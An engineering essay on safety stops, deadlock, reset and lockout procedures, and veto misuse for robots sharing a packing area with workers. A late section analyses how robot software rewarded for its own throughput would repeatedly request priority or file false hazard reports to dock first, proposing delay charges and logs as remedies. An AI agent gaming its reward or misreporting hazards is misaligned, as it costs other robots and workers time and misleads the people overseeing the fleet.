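Fleet control can send a mobile robot a message to cancel its order, but it can't rely on that message to stop the robot. VDA specifies the same best-effort delivery for cancellations as for zone requests, so a cancellation can get lost if the robot is in a dead spot.

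A robot that loses its connection keeps driving to its last released waypoint, whereas a watchdog would stop it. If that waypoint is 12 m away, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s drives for another eight seconds while nobody can reach it over the network. The message server reports the lost connection to fleet control with a more reliable form of delivery, but fleet control cannot reach the robot either.

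A robot may not stop at once even when a cancellation reaches it. A robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next feasible waypoint, and any robot must finish actions that its software cannot cancel. VDA calls cancellation unreliable and tells fleet control to treat any released route as already driven.

A message that the network repeats until it arrives can still arrive too late, so stronger delivery guarantees would not solve the problem. Fleet control can limit how far a robot travels without new permission by releasing only 3 m of route at a time. The robot then needs a new release at least every two seconds, or it stops and waits. This makes traffic easier to control, but a robot whose scanner has failed will still drive the released 3 m if someone is standing there.

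### One operator and many robots

ISO 13855 defines the overall response time as starting when the safeguard is triggered, so this time excludes how long a person takes to notice a danger, decide to act and reach the button.

Noticing the danger can be the slowest step for a remote operator with several screens. Suppose the operator looks at six camera views in turn, for two seconds each. A danger that begins at a random moment goes unseen for about four seconds on average, and for ten at worst. A mobile robot travels about 6 m in four seconds.

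Alarms that direct the operator to the right screen shorten this, as long as the operator is free. If alarms come at random and each takes s seconds to handle, the average wait is

ρs / 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With six robots that each raise six alarms an hour, and 30 seconds per alarm, ρ is 0.3 and the average wait is 6.4 seconds. With twelve robots, ρ is 0.6 and the wait is 22.5 seconds. Doubling the number of robots more than triples the wait.

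Simulations also suggest that one person cannot handle many robots. *Should we get involved?* (2025) modelled teams of four to ten robots in nuclear decommissioning and found that human intervention lengthened the time to complete a request for every team size. It cites an earlier simulation of surveillance drones by Humann and Pollard, in which one operator could effectively control up to three. Neither result should be used in a safety calculation, because the operators were also simulated and the tasks did not involve stopping a robot in an emergency. The installer should time the actual operators with unannounced alarms during normal work and use the slowest responses in the calculation.

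### Which vetoes must be local

The distance to the hazard determines how long a veto can take. If a person is standing D metres in front of the robot, braking must begin within (D − v²/2a)/v seconds. If the person is walking towards it at v_h, the limit is (D − v²/2a − v_hv/a)/(v + v_h), because the gap closes faster and keeps closing during braking. For the mobile robot at 1.5 m/s, without safety margins, this gives:

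| Distance when the danger appears | Person standing still | Person walking towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.17 s | Too late |
| 2 m | 0.83 s | Too late |
| 3 m | 1.5 s | 0.21 s |
| 5 m | 2.8 s | 0.85 s |
| 10 m | 6.2 s | 2.5 s |

At 2 m, even an instant signal would not stop the robot before it reached someone walking towards it. The robot therefore has to drive slowly wherever people can appear at short range, such as beside the packer's bench. At 0.5 m/s, its scanner needs a detection distance of only 1.35 m, compared with 3.44 m at full speed.

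Within a few metres, a veto must have a short and predictable delay. A mobile robot's scanner and stop button must therefore act through the robot's own safety controller. The light curtain and gate switch must act through a wired connection to the arm cell's controller. Contact detection must be built into the arm, and the humanoid must be able to reach a balanced stand without the network.

The wall buttons in the aisle are a harder case because their signal has to reach the mobile robots and the humanoid by radio. The buttons need a safety protocol with heartbeats, and each robot must have its own watchdog so that it stops if the link is broken or jammed. The draft second edition of IEC 62745, the standard for wireless operator controls, has requirements for stop functions and lost communication. It does not cover other wireless links between parts of machines, such as a link between the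 arm cell's safety controller and a mobile robot, so the installer has to justify that link's delay separately.

A veto can be remote if a late message only makes a robot wait. Fleet control can therefore take several seconds to decide whether a robot may enter the docking zone. Closing a zone before somebody enters can also take time, provided the person waits until every robot has acknowledged the closure. The remote operator and the AI monitor can stop robots for dangers that develop slowly, such as a pallet that begins to lean, but both would be too slow if a person stepped out 2 m in front of a robot. If the monitor uses a language model, it may also be too slow for some of the dangers that develop slowly.

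## Preventing deadlock and lifting a stop

Even fast, reliable and correct vetoes can bring the whole packing area to a standstill. If each robot waits for another to move first, none can move, although nothing is broken and nobody is in danger. Someone then has to restart the robots, which is more dangerous than the deadlock.

### Two arms waiting for each other

Suppose only one arm at a time may be in the space above the transfer table, and only one above the dock. Arm A has taken an item out of a tote on the docked mobile robot and has to put it on the table. Arm B has picked up an empty tote from the table and has to return it to the same robot. Each arm has to enter the space the other occupies, so neither can finish its task.

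A wait-for graph shows the problem. It has a point for each robot and an arrow from each waiting robot to the one it is waiting for:

```
arm A  -- waits for the table -->  arm B
arm B  -- waits for the dock  -->  arm A
```

If each zone has room for one robot, a closed loop of robots, each waiting for the next, is a deadlock. Without such a loop, at least one robot isn't waiting for another and can move.

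The deadlock between the two arms also blocks robots outside the loop, so five of the six robots are stopped. The docked robot has to stay until both arms have withdrawn, a second mobile robot is waiting for the dock, and the humanoid is standing at the table with a parcel.

Some loops of waiting robots are harder to find because no single controller records every wait. Suppose mobile robot 1 must stay docked until arm A empties its tote. Arm A needs an empty carton, which mobile robot 2 is bringing, and robot 2 is waiting for robot 1 to leave the dock. Fleet control records that robot 2 is waiting for robot 1, but only the arm cell's controller records that arm A is waiting for the carton.

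VDA lists detecting and resolving deadlocks as a function of fleet control but does not specify how to do it. Fleet control can build the graph for mobile robots from the status of their zone requests. The arms send no such requests, so the installer has to make the cell's controller report what each arm holds and needs.

### The four Coffman conditions

In 1971, the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues described four conditions for a deadlock between computer programs. They apply equally to the two arms:

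- **Mutual exclusion:** Only one arm can use a zone at a time.
- **Hold and wait:** An arm keeps its zone while it waits for another.
- **No preemption:** Nothing can take a zone away from the arm that holds it.
- **Circular wait:** The arrows form a loop.

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so removing one is enough to prevent it. A second transfer table would make conflicts rarer, but mutual exclusion has to stay because two arms in the same space could collide. The usual remedies remove one of the other three conditions.

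| Remedy | Condition removed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of zones | Circular wait | Robots reserve zones before they need them |
| Approval for all zones before entry | Hold and wait | Works fully only if fleet control grants them together |
| Leases | No preemption | The robot may still be in the zone when its lease ends |
| Rotating priority | No preemption | The losing robot needs room to withdraw |

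For a fixed order, the designer numbers the zones, say 1 for the dock and 2 for the table. An arm that holds a zone may then request only zones with higher numbers. This prevents deadlock because each arm in a loop would be waiting for a zone with a higher number than the one it holds, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round and return to the start. However, arm B must now reserve the dock before it goes to the table. If it spends 4 seconds at the table and 3 at the dock, it blocks the dock for 7 seconds instead of 3.

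VDA 5050 requires a robot to have a grant for every overlapping RELEASE zone before it enters. This only partly removes hold and wait, because fleet control does not have to issue the grants together. One robot could hold a grant for the first zone and another robot a grant for the second, leaving both waiting outside. This deadlock is easier to clear because fleet control can revoke a grant without either robot having to reverse. Granting all the zones at once or none is better still. The rule also covers only overlapping zones, so a robot can still enter one zone and wait there for the next one on its route.

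A lease breaks a deadlock only if the robot leaves the space when the lease runs out. Unlike memory, which can be taken back from a program instantly, the space above the table stays occupied until the arm moves. A lease therefore does not free the docking zone, where the sensible response to a lost permission is STOP. It works in a zone set to EVACUATE, or for an arm with an approved exit. If both arms' leases end together, both may withdraw, come back and meet again. This is a livelock, in which robots keep moving without getting anything done. Making the arms wait different lengths of time before returning prevents it.

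Rotating priority lets one arm go first and makes the other withdraw. The winner changes each time so that neither arm always loses. The priority decides only which robot yields, and it must never lift a stop.

A fixed order for claiming zones suits the arms in the packing area because their jobs rarely change. For the mobile robots, fleet control can grant each robot all the zones it needs at once. Both rules still need a fallback, since a robot that breaks down can hold a zone indefinitely.

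### Supervisors that only forbid

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, explains why separately tested vetoes can fail together. It describes a system as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. A supervisor can forbid some events, such as "arm A enters the table space", but not others, such as "the packer interrupts the light curtain", and it cannot cause any event.

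A supervisor is nonblocking if the system can still finish its task from any state it reaches. Suppose arm A is at the dock and needs to move to the table, while arm B is at the table and needs to move to the dock. One supervisor keeps the arms from meeting at the table, and another keeps them from meeting at the dock. The table supervisor alone would let B move to the dock, and the dock supervisor alone would let A move to the table, so each is nonblocking. Together they forbid both moves, and the arms deadlock.

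Let L₁ and L₂ be the sets of complete runs that the two supervisors allow, and let pre(L) be the set of all beginnings of the runs in L. The supervisors do not conflict if

pre(L₁ ∩ L₂) = pre(L₁) ∩ pre(L₂).

If both veto holders allow the first steps of a task, there must be at least one way to finish it from there that both also allow. No such way exists once arm A has entered the dock space and arm B has entered the table space.

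The two-arm case is small enough to check by hand. If each arm can be idle, in its first zone, in its second zone or finished, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Two are collisions, and exactly one of the other 14 is a deadlock. To avoid it, a supervisor has to forbid only two more steps: arm A entering the dock space while arm B is at the table, and arm B entering the table space while arm A is at the dock.

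However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Six robots with ten states each have a million possible combinations. Software can search that many, but the installer must repeat the search whenever someone adds a veto, because testing the new veto alone would miss conflicts with the old ones.

### Deadlock from safety filters

Some vetoes adjust a planned movement instead of simply allowing or blocking it. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the limit of safety. Software changes the planned movement as little as possible to keep the value from becoming negative, but many small corrections can add up to a complete stop.

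Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed robots that each run such a filter. For two robots at a distance D, with a required minimum D_s, the function is h = D² − D_s². The filter ensures that

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ determines how quickly the robots may approach the limit. If they share this duty equally and drive straight towards each other, each may move at no more than γ(D² − D_s²)/4D. With D_s = 1 m and γ = 2 per second, that is 0.75 m/s at a distance of 2 m, about 0.1 m/s at 1.1 m, and zero at 1 m.

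Two robots always deadlock if each one's destination lies behind the other on the same straight line. Grover and colleagues proved that this happens however strongly each controller drives its robot towards its goal. The filter picks the permitted movement closest to the planned one. Each robot plans to drive straight ahead, so once they are as close as the filter allows, the closest permitted movement is to stay still, even though driving around the other robot would be safe.

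In these deadlocks, the pull towards the goal exactly balances the push from the safety rule. The filter is working correctly, so a fault detector will find nothing wrong. In one experiment, three small Khepera robots froze like this and somebody had to free them by hand. A small random movement can break the balance, but the robots may freeze again. The researchers therefore designed controllers that provably leave the deadlock, and demonstrated them with two and three robots in simulation and on real Kheperas. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when the robots need such help.

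Crowding makes deadlock worse. In Inside Science's *Teams Of Robots Coordinate Tight, Crash-less Maneuvers* (2016), Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist then at Georgia Tech, said that with about a hundred robots, some collision was always possible, so the safety controllers kept taking over and "the robots just stop doing stuff". His team let robots come closer to teammates that followed the same rules, but kept the full distance from outsiders. When small robots arranged in a square had to swap places with those opposite, they circled each other and drove on.

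Egerstedt considered this no riskier than ordinary safety control, but the argument depends on teammates behaving as expected. Carlo Pinciroli, a swarm researcher outside the team, wanted to see tests with much larger groups and with robots that break down. In the packing area, smaller distances could apply only between the mobile robots, because the packer and technician do not follow the robots' rules.

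A newer design makes one robot yield before the filter has to intervene. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, studied robots in straight corridors that cross. A central controller chooses each robot's acceleration u and allows at most one robot at a time into the conflict region, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. For two robots, the calculation includes the cost

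u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂),

where u_m is the strongest braking, a negative number, and the q values express who should yield. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to let robot 2 through.

This priority is a preference rather than a fixed crossing order, so a broken-down robot that has priority need not block the others. Rostomyan and colleagues proved that deadlock cannot occur under certain conditions, and their simulations included robot failures. However, the proof assumes identical robots and a controller with information about all of them. A mixed fleet with unreliable Wi-Fi may not meet those assumptions.

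### Experiments with priority and negotiation

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* tested negotiation on two real robot arms that placed sixteen 3 cm blocks on a grid from opposite sides of a table. Simulated springs pulled each gripper towards its goal and pushed it away from the other arm. When the arms' paths crossed, these forces could cancel out. In one run without negotiation, the arms froze after about 25 seconds and still hadn't placed their two blocks after 150 seconds.

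The remedy starts with a stall detector, which adds up the sizes of all the forces on an arm and subtracts the size of the net force. If a goal spring pulls the arm with 15 N and the other arm pushes back with 15 N, the sizes add up to 30 N and the net force is zero. The 30 N difference exceeds the 4 N threshold, so the detector classifies the arm as stalled.

One arm then gets priority. An arm that is gripping or releasing a block near another robot goes first, as does one within 6 cm of its target. Otherwise, the arms draw lots, and the chance of winning is

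P(i) = e^(−αcᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−αcⱼ),

where cᵢ is the number of times arm i has already won and α sets how much that counts against it. With α = 1, an arm that has won once has an 88% chance against one that has won three times. The winner keeps its priority until it reaches its goal, while the other arms suspend their tasks and only move out of the way. In the example run, the arms were moving again within 0.1 seconds of the stall being detected.

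The paper's summary reports that negotiation reduced the probability of getting stuck from up to 61.2% to zero, but these figures are not comparable. The 61.2% is the calculated chance that straight paths cross when three robots each move a block, assuming every crossing causes a deadlock. With two robots, it is 28.4%. The zero is an observed result, as no deadlock remained unresolved in any of the five runs for each team size and task. The tests with three and four robots were simulated. The researchers say that rare exceptions may exist.

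The winner also stops avoiding other robots, though it still avoids people. In the packing area, the safety controller must therefore be able to stop the winning arm if the losing arm doesn't withdraw, for example because its brakes are on.

An older simulation shows why priority has to last long enough for one robot to give way. In *A Fairness-Oriented Control Framework for Safety-Critical Multi-Robot Systems* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one robot at a time had the authority to plan its path, treating the others as moving obstacles. Simply rotating this authority could itself cause a deadlock, because two robots close together kept passing it back and forth without either giving way. Shi and colleagues therefore gave it to whichever nearby robot could make the most progress.

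The study compared alternating authority with a fixed ranking, in which lower-ranked robots wait for higher-ranked ones. In the search-and-rescue scenario, alternating authority shortened the task from 20.8–22.6 seconds to 17.6–18.3 seconds, and the smallest distance between robots rose from under 0.5 m to more than 1 m. The study didn't measure how often either method deadlocked, so the results are better evidence that alternating authority smooths traffic than that it prevents deadlocks.

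Robots can also learn when to give way. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, with conventional path-planning rules in seven grid layouts, from narrow corridors to warehouses, and then tested the learning approach in a separate logistics simulator. Reinforcement learning did better than rules in complex, crowded layouts. It worked best when the robots trained with shared information but acted on their own observations. In simple or spacious layouts, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing. The packing area has only three mobile robots and one dock, so it is better to start with rules.

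Whichever method decides which robot goes first, the robots still need to brake if it fails. In *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications*, Yu and Dimarogonas (2021) combine a planning order for each pair of neighbouring robots with an emergency brake, and prove that the robots never collide. But a guarantee against collisions does not rule out deadlock. If a designer sets the order separately for each pair, three robots can wait for each other in a circle, so all the pairs should follow one ranking.

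### Who may reset a stop

In the reflector accident from the first section, a signal from the newly cleaned sensor was enough to restart the robot. OSHA lists inadequate safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout (locking the power off) among the possible causes. It also says nobody should service a robot in automatic mode unless a safeguard stops the robot and prevents it from restarting.

A stop should therefore generally remain in force after its cause has gone, until somebody resets it. OSHA describes an exception for monitored standstill, in which the robot may resume automatically if sensors keep checking the space and confirm that nobody is in it. Arm B's light curtain cannot confirm this alone. The earlier calculation placed it at least 790 mm from the arm's reach, and a person could stand in that gap without interrupting the beams. Automatic resumption therefore also needs a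 scanner that covers the gap.

The reset button should be outside the cell, where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone. If a pallet hides one corner, the designer can add a second button there, which someone must press before walking out and pressing the main one within a few seconds. The person doing the reset should find out why the robot stopped and check that nobody is inside and that loads are secure. OSHA warns that people under pressure to resume work may overlook where their colleagues are standing.

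| Stop | Who lifts it | Where | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Packer, or automatically if a scanner covers the gap | Outside the curtain | Nobody is behind the beams |
| Open gate | Technician, as the last person out | Outside the gate | Everyone is out and the key is back in its switch |
| Emergency stop in the cell | Technician, after speaking to whoever pressed it | At the pressed button, then at the gate | Nobody is trapped and the cause is clear |
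| Button on a mobile robot | Packer or technician | At the robot | Nobody is close to it, and its position is correct |
| Wall button in the aisle | Technician | At the button, then zone by zone | A walk through every zone |
| Remote stop | Remote operator, with a floor worker's agreement | At the console | The floor worker has checked the area |

VDA 5050 distinguishes emergency stops that someone must acknowledge on the robot (MANUAL) from facility stops that someone acknowledges remotely (REMOTE). Remote acknowledgement saves walking to every robot, but cameras may miss a person behind a pallet, so someone should check the floor first.

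A robot's unfinished order can also make it move unexpectedly. Under VDA 5050, a robot never deletes its order because of an error, so one that stopped halfway down the aisle may drive on as soon as the error clears. That would combine the reset and the restart in one action, so the installer should make the robot wait for a separate start command. If someone has pushed the robot aside in the meantime and it can no longer determine its position, VDA 5050 forbids it to resume automatic driving.

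After an area-wide stop, fleet control should check which robot is in which zone, then restart the robots one at a time. Starting them all together can recreate the deadlock that led someone to press the button.

### Personal locks

A technician repairing arm A needs more protection than a reset button, because somebody else could press it. The US rule on lockout, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires workers to disconnect a machine from its energy supply and lock the disconnecting device in the off position before servicing that could expose them to an unexpected start. Pressing the emergency stop doesn't meet this requirement, because push buttons and selector switches don't count as disconnecting devices.

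The workers must also make stored energy safe, for instance by supporting a raised arm and releasing compressed air from its gripper. Before starting work, they check that the power is off. Disconnecting the arm cell does not cut power to the mobile robots or the humanoid, which carry their own batteries. The technician has to disconnect those batteries separately or keep the robots out.

If a lock isn't possible, workers may use a warning tag. A tag is like an advisory veto because it doesn't physically hold the switch. OSHA warns that tags can give a false sense of security. A "zone closed" message on fleet control's screen has the same weakness.

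When several people work on a machine, each needs a personal veto over restarting it. In a common arrangement, they lock the switches and put the keys in a box. Each worker attaches a personal lock to the box when starting work and removes it when finished, so nobody can take out the keys until the last lock is gone. One authorised worker keeps track of who is still exposed. If two outside electricians help the technician, the box has three locks, and two of the three people cannot restart arm A while the third person's lock is still on.

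Before removing the locks, the workers check that no tools are left inside, the machine is intact and everyone is in a safe place. Before the machine starts, they must tell affected colleagues that the locks are off. Protection has to continue without a gap at a shift change. The simplest way to ensure this is for the incoming technician to attach a lock before the outgoing technician removes theirs.

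Sometimes a worker goes home and leaves a lock behind. Normally only the person who attached a lock may remove it, but the employer can have it removed under a written procedure for which staff have been trained. OSHA requires three steps:

1. Verify that the owner is not on the site.
2. Make all reasonable efforts to tell the owner that the lock is gone.
3. Make sure the owner knows this before starting work there again.

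The first step requires someone to search the cell. An unanswered phone call is not enough, because the owner could be lying injured behind the arm. The third step protects a worker who returns the next morning and assumes the machine is still locked.

The technician may also need power briefly to test or move arm A. The rule allows this, but everyone must first clear away their tools, leave the area and remove their locks. Afterwards, they disconnect the power and reattach the locks before continuing.

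### Freeing a trapped person

This procedure for moving a locked-out machine requires everyone to leave first, so the employer cannot use it to free a technician whose hand is under arm A. The employer needs a separate rescue plan based on the manufacturer's instructions for each robot.

The first person to arrive should press the emergency stop, even if the arm is already still, and call for help. Nobody should press the reset. The stop must also keep arm B and the mobile robots from moving, because rescuers will be standing in their paths. One person should direct the rescue, so that two helpers don't push the arm in opposite directions, and should keep talking to the technician.

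The helpers then need to work out what will happen when they release a brake. The brakes may be the only thing holding the arm up, so releasing the wrong joint could drop the arm's full weight onto the hand. They should first support the arm and its load with a strap or a solid block, then release one joint at a time and move the arm by hand, back the way it came if possible. The release control should work only while someone holds it, so that letting go reapplies the brake.

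Some brakes need electricity to open, so a cell that uses them should have a separate supply that can open them when the power is off, without driving the motors. If the arm is too heavy to move, unbolting the gripper may free the trapped hand. Driving the arm with its motors is a last resort, because a fault may have caused the accident and the arm could move the wrong way. If it is unavoidable, a trained person who can see the hand should use the teach pendant in manual mode at the lowest speed, with all other robots locked out and a second person at the emergency stop.

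Releasing a badly crushed hand can start heavy bleeding, so if the technician's condition is stable, the helpers should ask the emergency services before moving the robot arm.

A mobile robot that has pinned someone against a wall needs a way to release its wheel brakes, and the humanoid needs marked places where people can lift it safely. The tools should hang outside the fence, beside the gate. Staff on every shift should practise with a dummy hand, including on a raised arm gripping a load, where choosing the wrong brake does the most harm.

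## Needless stops and misuse of the veto

Few stops involve a trapped person, and many involve no danger. Some needless stops come from detector errors. Others come from people or robots that are entitled to veto but do so too readily or for their own advantage. The opposite problem occurs when a worker sees a danger and doesn't press the button.

| Problem | Example in the packing area | First remedy to try |
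|---|---|---|
| Honest false stop | Dust on a scanner stops a mobile robot | A better detector or a smaller span of control |
| Excessive caution | The remote operator stops arm B for every crooked carton | A review of past stops |
| Strategic use | A mobile robot holds others back to reach the dock first | A charge for the delay it causes |
| Obstruction | A delivery driver blocks a robot as a joke | A quick visit from a member of staff |
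| Reluctance to stop | A new packer sees arm A drift off its path and says nothing | Support for people who stop robots, even by mistake |

### Stops that cost other people time

A company can accidentally encourage too much caution. Suppose the remote operator sees a carton that might slide off the pallet onto an empty floor. Stopping arm B costs €2 in lost work, and a fall would cost €200 in damaged goods, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a fall is above 1%. An operator who gets blamed for damaged goods but never for delays will stop the arm even when the chance is much lower.

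Driverless taxis have shown that a stopped robot can hold up others. A Motor1 article, *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo robotaxis at an intersection and finally called the police. Fortune (2023) quoted a complaint that robotaxis in San Francisco had blocked fire engines. It also cited 12 reported incidents involving the city's transport agency in about half a year, including one in which a robotaxi blocked a bus in a narrow street.

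### People who block robots

Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. KQED reported that two men did this in San Francisco in 2024 and demanded the passenger's phone number. Gizmodo describes a crowd that immobilised three empty Waymos at about 2 a.m. and climbed on them.

A man in Denver has stopped Waymos about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). He pulls up in front of a car, puts traffic cones around it and throws eggs. The cones stop the car because Waymo's software treats them as marking a no-go area. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000 and that the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it found no damage.

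A robotaxi that drove at people who blocked it would be much more dangerous than one that waits. But waiting can leave a passenger exposed to an attacker. According to Hoodline (2026), Waymo told riders that it would not remotely order a car to leave while someone was nearby, and passengers cannot take over driving.

The robots in the packing area carry no passengers, so a blocked robot usually loses only time. Unless it has to clear the fire exit, it should stay stopped and alert the remote operator, who can send someone over if the obstruction lasts longer than, say, 30 seconds. The installer should not make the scanners less sensitive to people to discourage pranks, because a scanner cannot distinguish a prankster from a packer who has stopped to tie a shoelace.

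### Stopping others to go first

There is little evidence on whether robots or their vendors abuse vetoes to get ahead of competitors. The Denver case comes closest, because the man's car belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a rival of Waymo, but his motive is unknown, and he is a person rather than a competing robot.

A robot can stay in a RELEASE zone longer than it needs to, which keeps other robots out. VDA 5050 also leaves the order of entry to fleet control, so a vendor that supplies both fleet control and some of the robots could favour its own robots.

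A reward for throughput can unintentionally encourage robots to misuse the veto. Suppose the three mobile robots come from different vendors, and each robot's software earns one point for every second it saves that robot. A robot can ask fleet control to hold the others back while it docks. Each request saves robot 1 eight seconds and delays the other two by ten seconds each. Robot 1 gains 8 points, so it makes the request every time, although the three robots together lose 12 seconds.

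If each of the three robots does this at all 40 of its dockings in a shift, and the effects add up, each saves 320 seconds through its own requests and loses 800 seconds to requests from the other two. Each ends up eight minutes worse off than if none had made any requests. But if only one robot stopped making requests, it would lose another 320 seconds.

Fleet control can change the sum by charging a robot for the delay it causes. If a request brings a benefit of g points and delays others by d seconds in total, and the charge is c points per second, the robot's reward is

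g − cd.

Suppose that an urgent tote is worth 60 points if it reaches a truck before the truck leaves, and that c = 1.

| | Ordinary tote | Urgent tote |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to robot 1 | 8 | 60 |
| Delay to the other robots | 20 s | 20 s |
| Reward without a charge | +8 | +60 |
| Reward with the charge | −12 | +40 |

With the charge, robot 1 requests priority only when its benefit exceeds the loss to the others. A charge above 0.4 points per second would make the ordinary request not worth making. At 4 points per second, the urgent request would bring a net loss of 20 points, so robot 1 would miss the truck to save the others 20 seconds. The charge should therefore match the loss that the delay causes. Fleet control can estimate this loss for mobile robots, but it needs data from the arm cell's controller to include delays to the arms.

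A quota is simpler because it requires no estimate of the delay. Five requests per shift would limit each robot to causing 100 seconds of delay. However, a robot that has used all five cannot make a request for an urgent tote, and one with requests left over may use them for ordinary totes at the end of the shift.

Both remedies create a new loophole if robots can still report hazards without penalty, as they should be able to. Robot 1 could report a hazard near the dock, wait for fleet control to hold the others back, and drive in. To close the loophole, the reporting robot should stop too, and the queue should keep the same order afterwards. Fleet control should also leave the stopped time out of every robot's score. Under these rules, no robot benefits from a false report or is penalized for an honest one.

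### Why people hesitate to stop work

People with permission to stop work don't always use it. A consultant quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor said that 97% of workers had authority to stop work, but that people spoke up only about 39% of the time when they saw something unsafe. In an October 2025 survey of 516 US professionals in high-risk industries by Avetta, which sells risk-management software, 68% regularly noticed safety risks and 72% chose not to report them. The consultant and Avetta both have an interest in the problem, and speaking up or filing a report is harder than pressing a button, so these figures don't show how often a packer would fail to stop a robot.

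Still, the reasons workers stay silent probably also keep them from pressing a stop button. An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals distinguishes the legal right to stop work from the feeling that colleagues will accept it. Workers may expect their supervisor to ignore them, or their colleagues to punish them for slowing the job. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) used focus groups to study decisions to stop work and concluded that they depend on the worker's surroundings as well as the worker's willingness. Job security, experience and team support all mattered.

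Formal stop-work policies can make workers' position worse. Some companies have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which also lets the company hold them accountable after an accident. The packer could then be blamed either for stopping arm B needlessly or for failing to stop it before an accident.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a setting where stopping was easy. A researcher went out with six maintenance crews at a water utility over three months. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew with more suitable equipment or staff, and they saw this as finding the best way to do the work, not as a safety decision. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do so, because the next crew would face the same problem.

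The study was small and covered only one organisation. Nobody can hand over a job while an arm is swinging towards them, but many dangers start as a job that looks slightly wrong. If arm A keeps fumbling a heavy bottle, the packer should be able to send the order to the bench by pressing one button. This is easier than declaring the arm unsafe, and it removes the problem before anyone needs an emergency stop.

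### From false stops to disabled safeguards

When a safeguard interrupts work too often, people may disable it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* surveyed 839 people, most of them safety specialists, from 2020 to 2022 about the companies they worked for or supervised. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had a disabled safeguard, including 10% where it was disabled permanently. The average is only a rough guide because respondents chose to take part and their estimates varied widely.

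About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, such as gates with a switch, compared with 15% for light curtains and similar devices. This favours a light curtain where the packer has to reach in all day.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires and an examination of 202 cases in metalworking companies. Of the reasons given in the questionnaires for disabling safeguards, 43% concerned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output. Disabling a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of the cases required no special tool or key.

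The chain from false stops to accidents is therefore plausible. With the twenty vetoers in the earlier example, most shifts have at least one false stop. Output falls, the packer and technician have to catch up, and somebody bridges the switch that keeps stopping arm B. Neither survey counted false stops, so the link from false stops to tampering is an inference. But DGUV lists safeguards that hinder work unnecessarily as a cause of tampering, and says that fault-prone machines can encourage it. In its survey, 63% of respondents said that people often disabled safeguards to find or clear faults, a higher share than for any other task.

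Finally, operators often leave a safeguard off after disabling it. Apfeld and colleagues found that when operators had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they left it disabled in automatic mode in more than two-thirds of cases. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. A bridged switch no longer seems dangerous to operators who have worked many shifts without an accident.

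Even a short bypass can outweigh the benefit of a better safety circuit. In the earlier example with shared failures, a second scanner reduced the probability of a missed stop from 0.01 to 0.0016 but nearly doubled the false stops. If the extra stops lead staff to switch both scanners off for a share b of the shift, the probability of a missed stop becomes

b + (1 − b) × 0.0016.

This exceeds 0.01 once b is above 0.84%, which is about four minutes of an eight-hour shift. People also tend to switch the scanners off while clearing a fault, when they are most likely to be in the cell.

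It is unclear whether tampering has declined since 2006. Apfeld and colleagues estimated that just under 37% of safeguards in their survey had been disabled, compared with 27.2% of machines in the later survey. But the earlier survey covered metalworking, and the later survey's figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines.

Half of DGUV's respondents recalled a case in which a superior knew a safeguard had been disabled. Where superiors tolerated tampering, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. This doesn't prove that tolerance caused the accidents, since an accident may also expose what a manager had known. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to disabled safeguards.

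### Removing the reasons for misuse

Better detectors and narrower spans should come first, because they reduce needless stops without discouraging anyone from using a veto. When DGUV asked what would prevent tampering, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery or controls that detect a bypass. A clear commitment from management came second, with 67%. A camera that causes fewer needless stops helps only if it doesn't miss more people, so the installer has to measure both false alarms and missed detections.

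Some work also needs its own safe mode. Apfeld and colleagues found no safe way to do the task with the safeguard in place on about 30–40% of the machines where operators had disabled one for automatic operation or setup. If the technician has to watch from close up as arm A grips a bottle, the cell should allow this at low speed with an enabling switch. Otherwise, the technician can't do the job without breaking a rule against bridging the gate switch.

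A log can show which detectors cause needless stops. For each stop, the controller should automatically record the device, the time and the sensor data, and a person who stops a robot should be able to add a reason afterwards. The log can also reveal strategic use of the veto. If robot 1 reports a hazard in 2% of its trips when no other robot needs the dock and in 15% when another robot is waiting, someone should check why. The difference doesn't prove cheating, because crowding alone could cause some of it.

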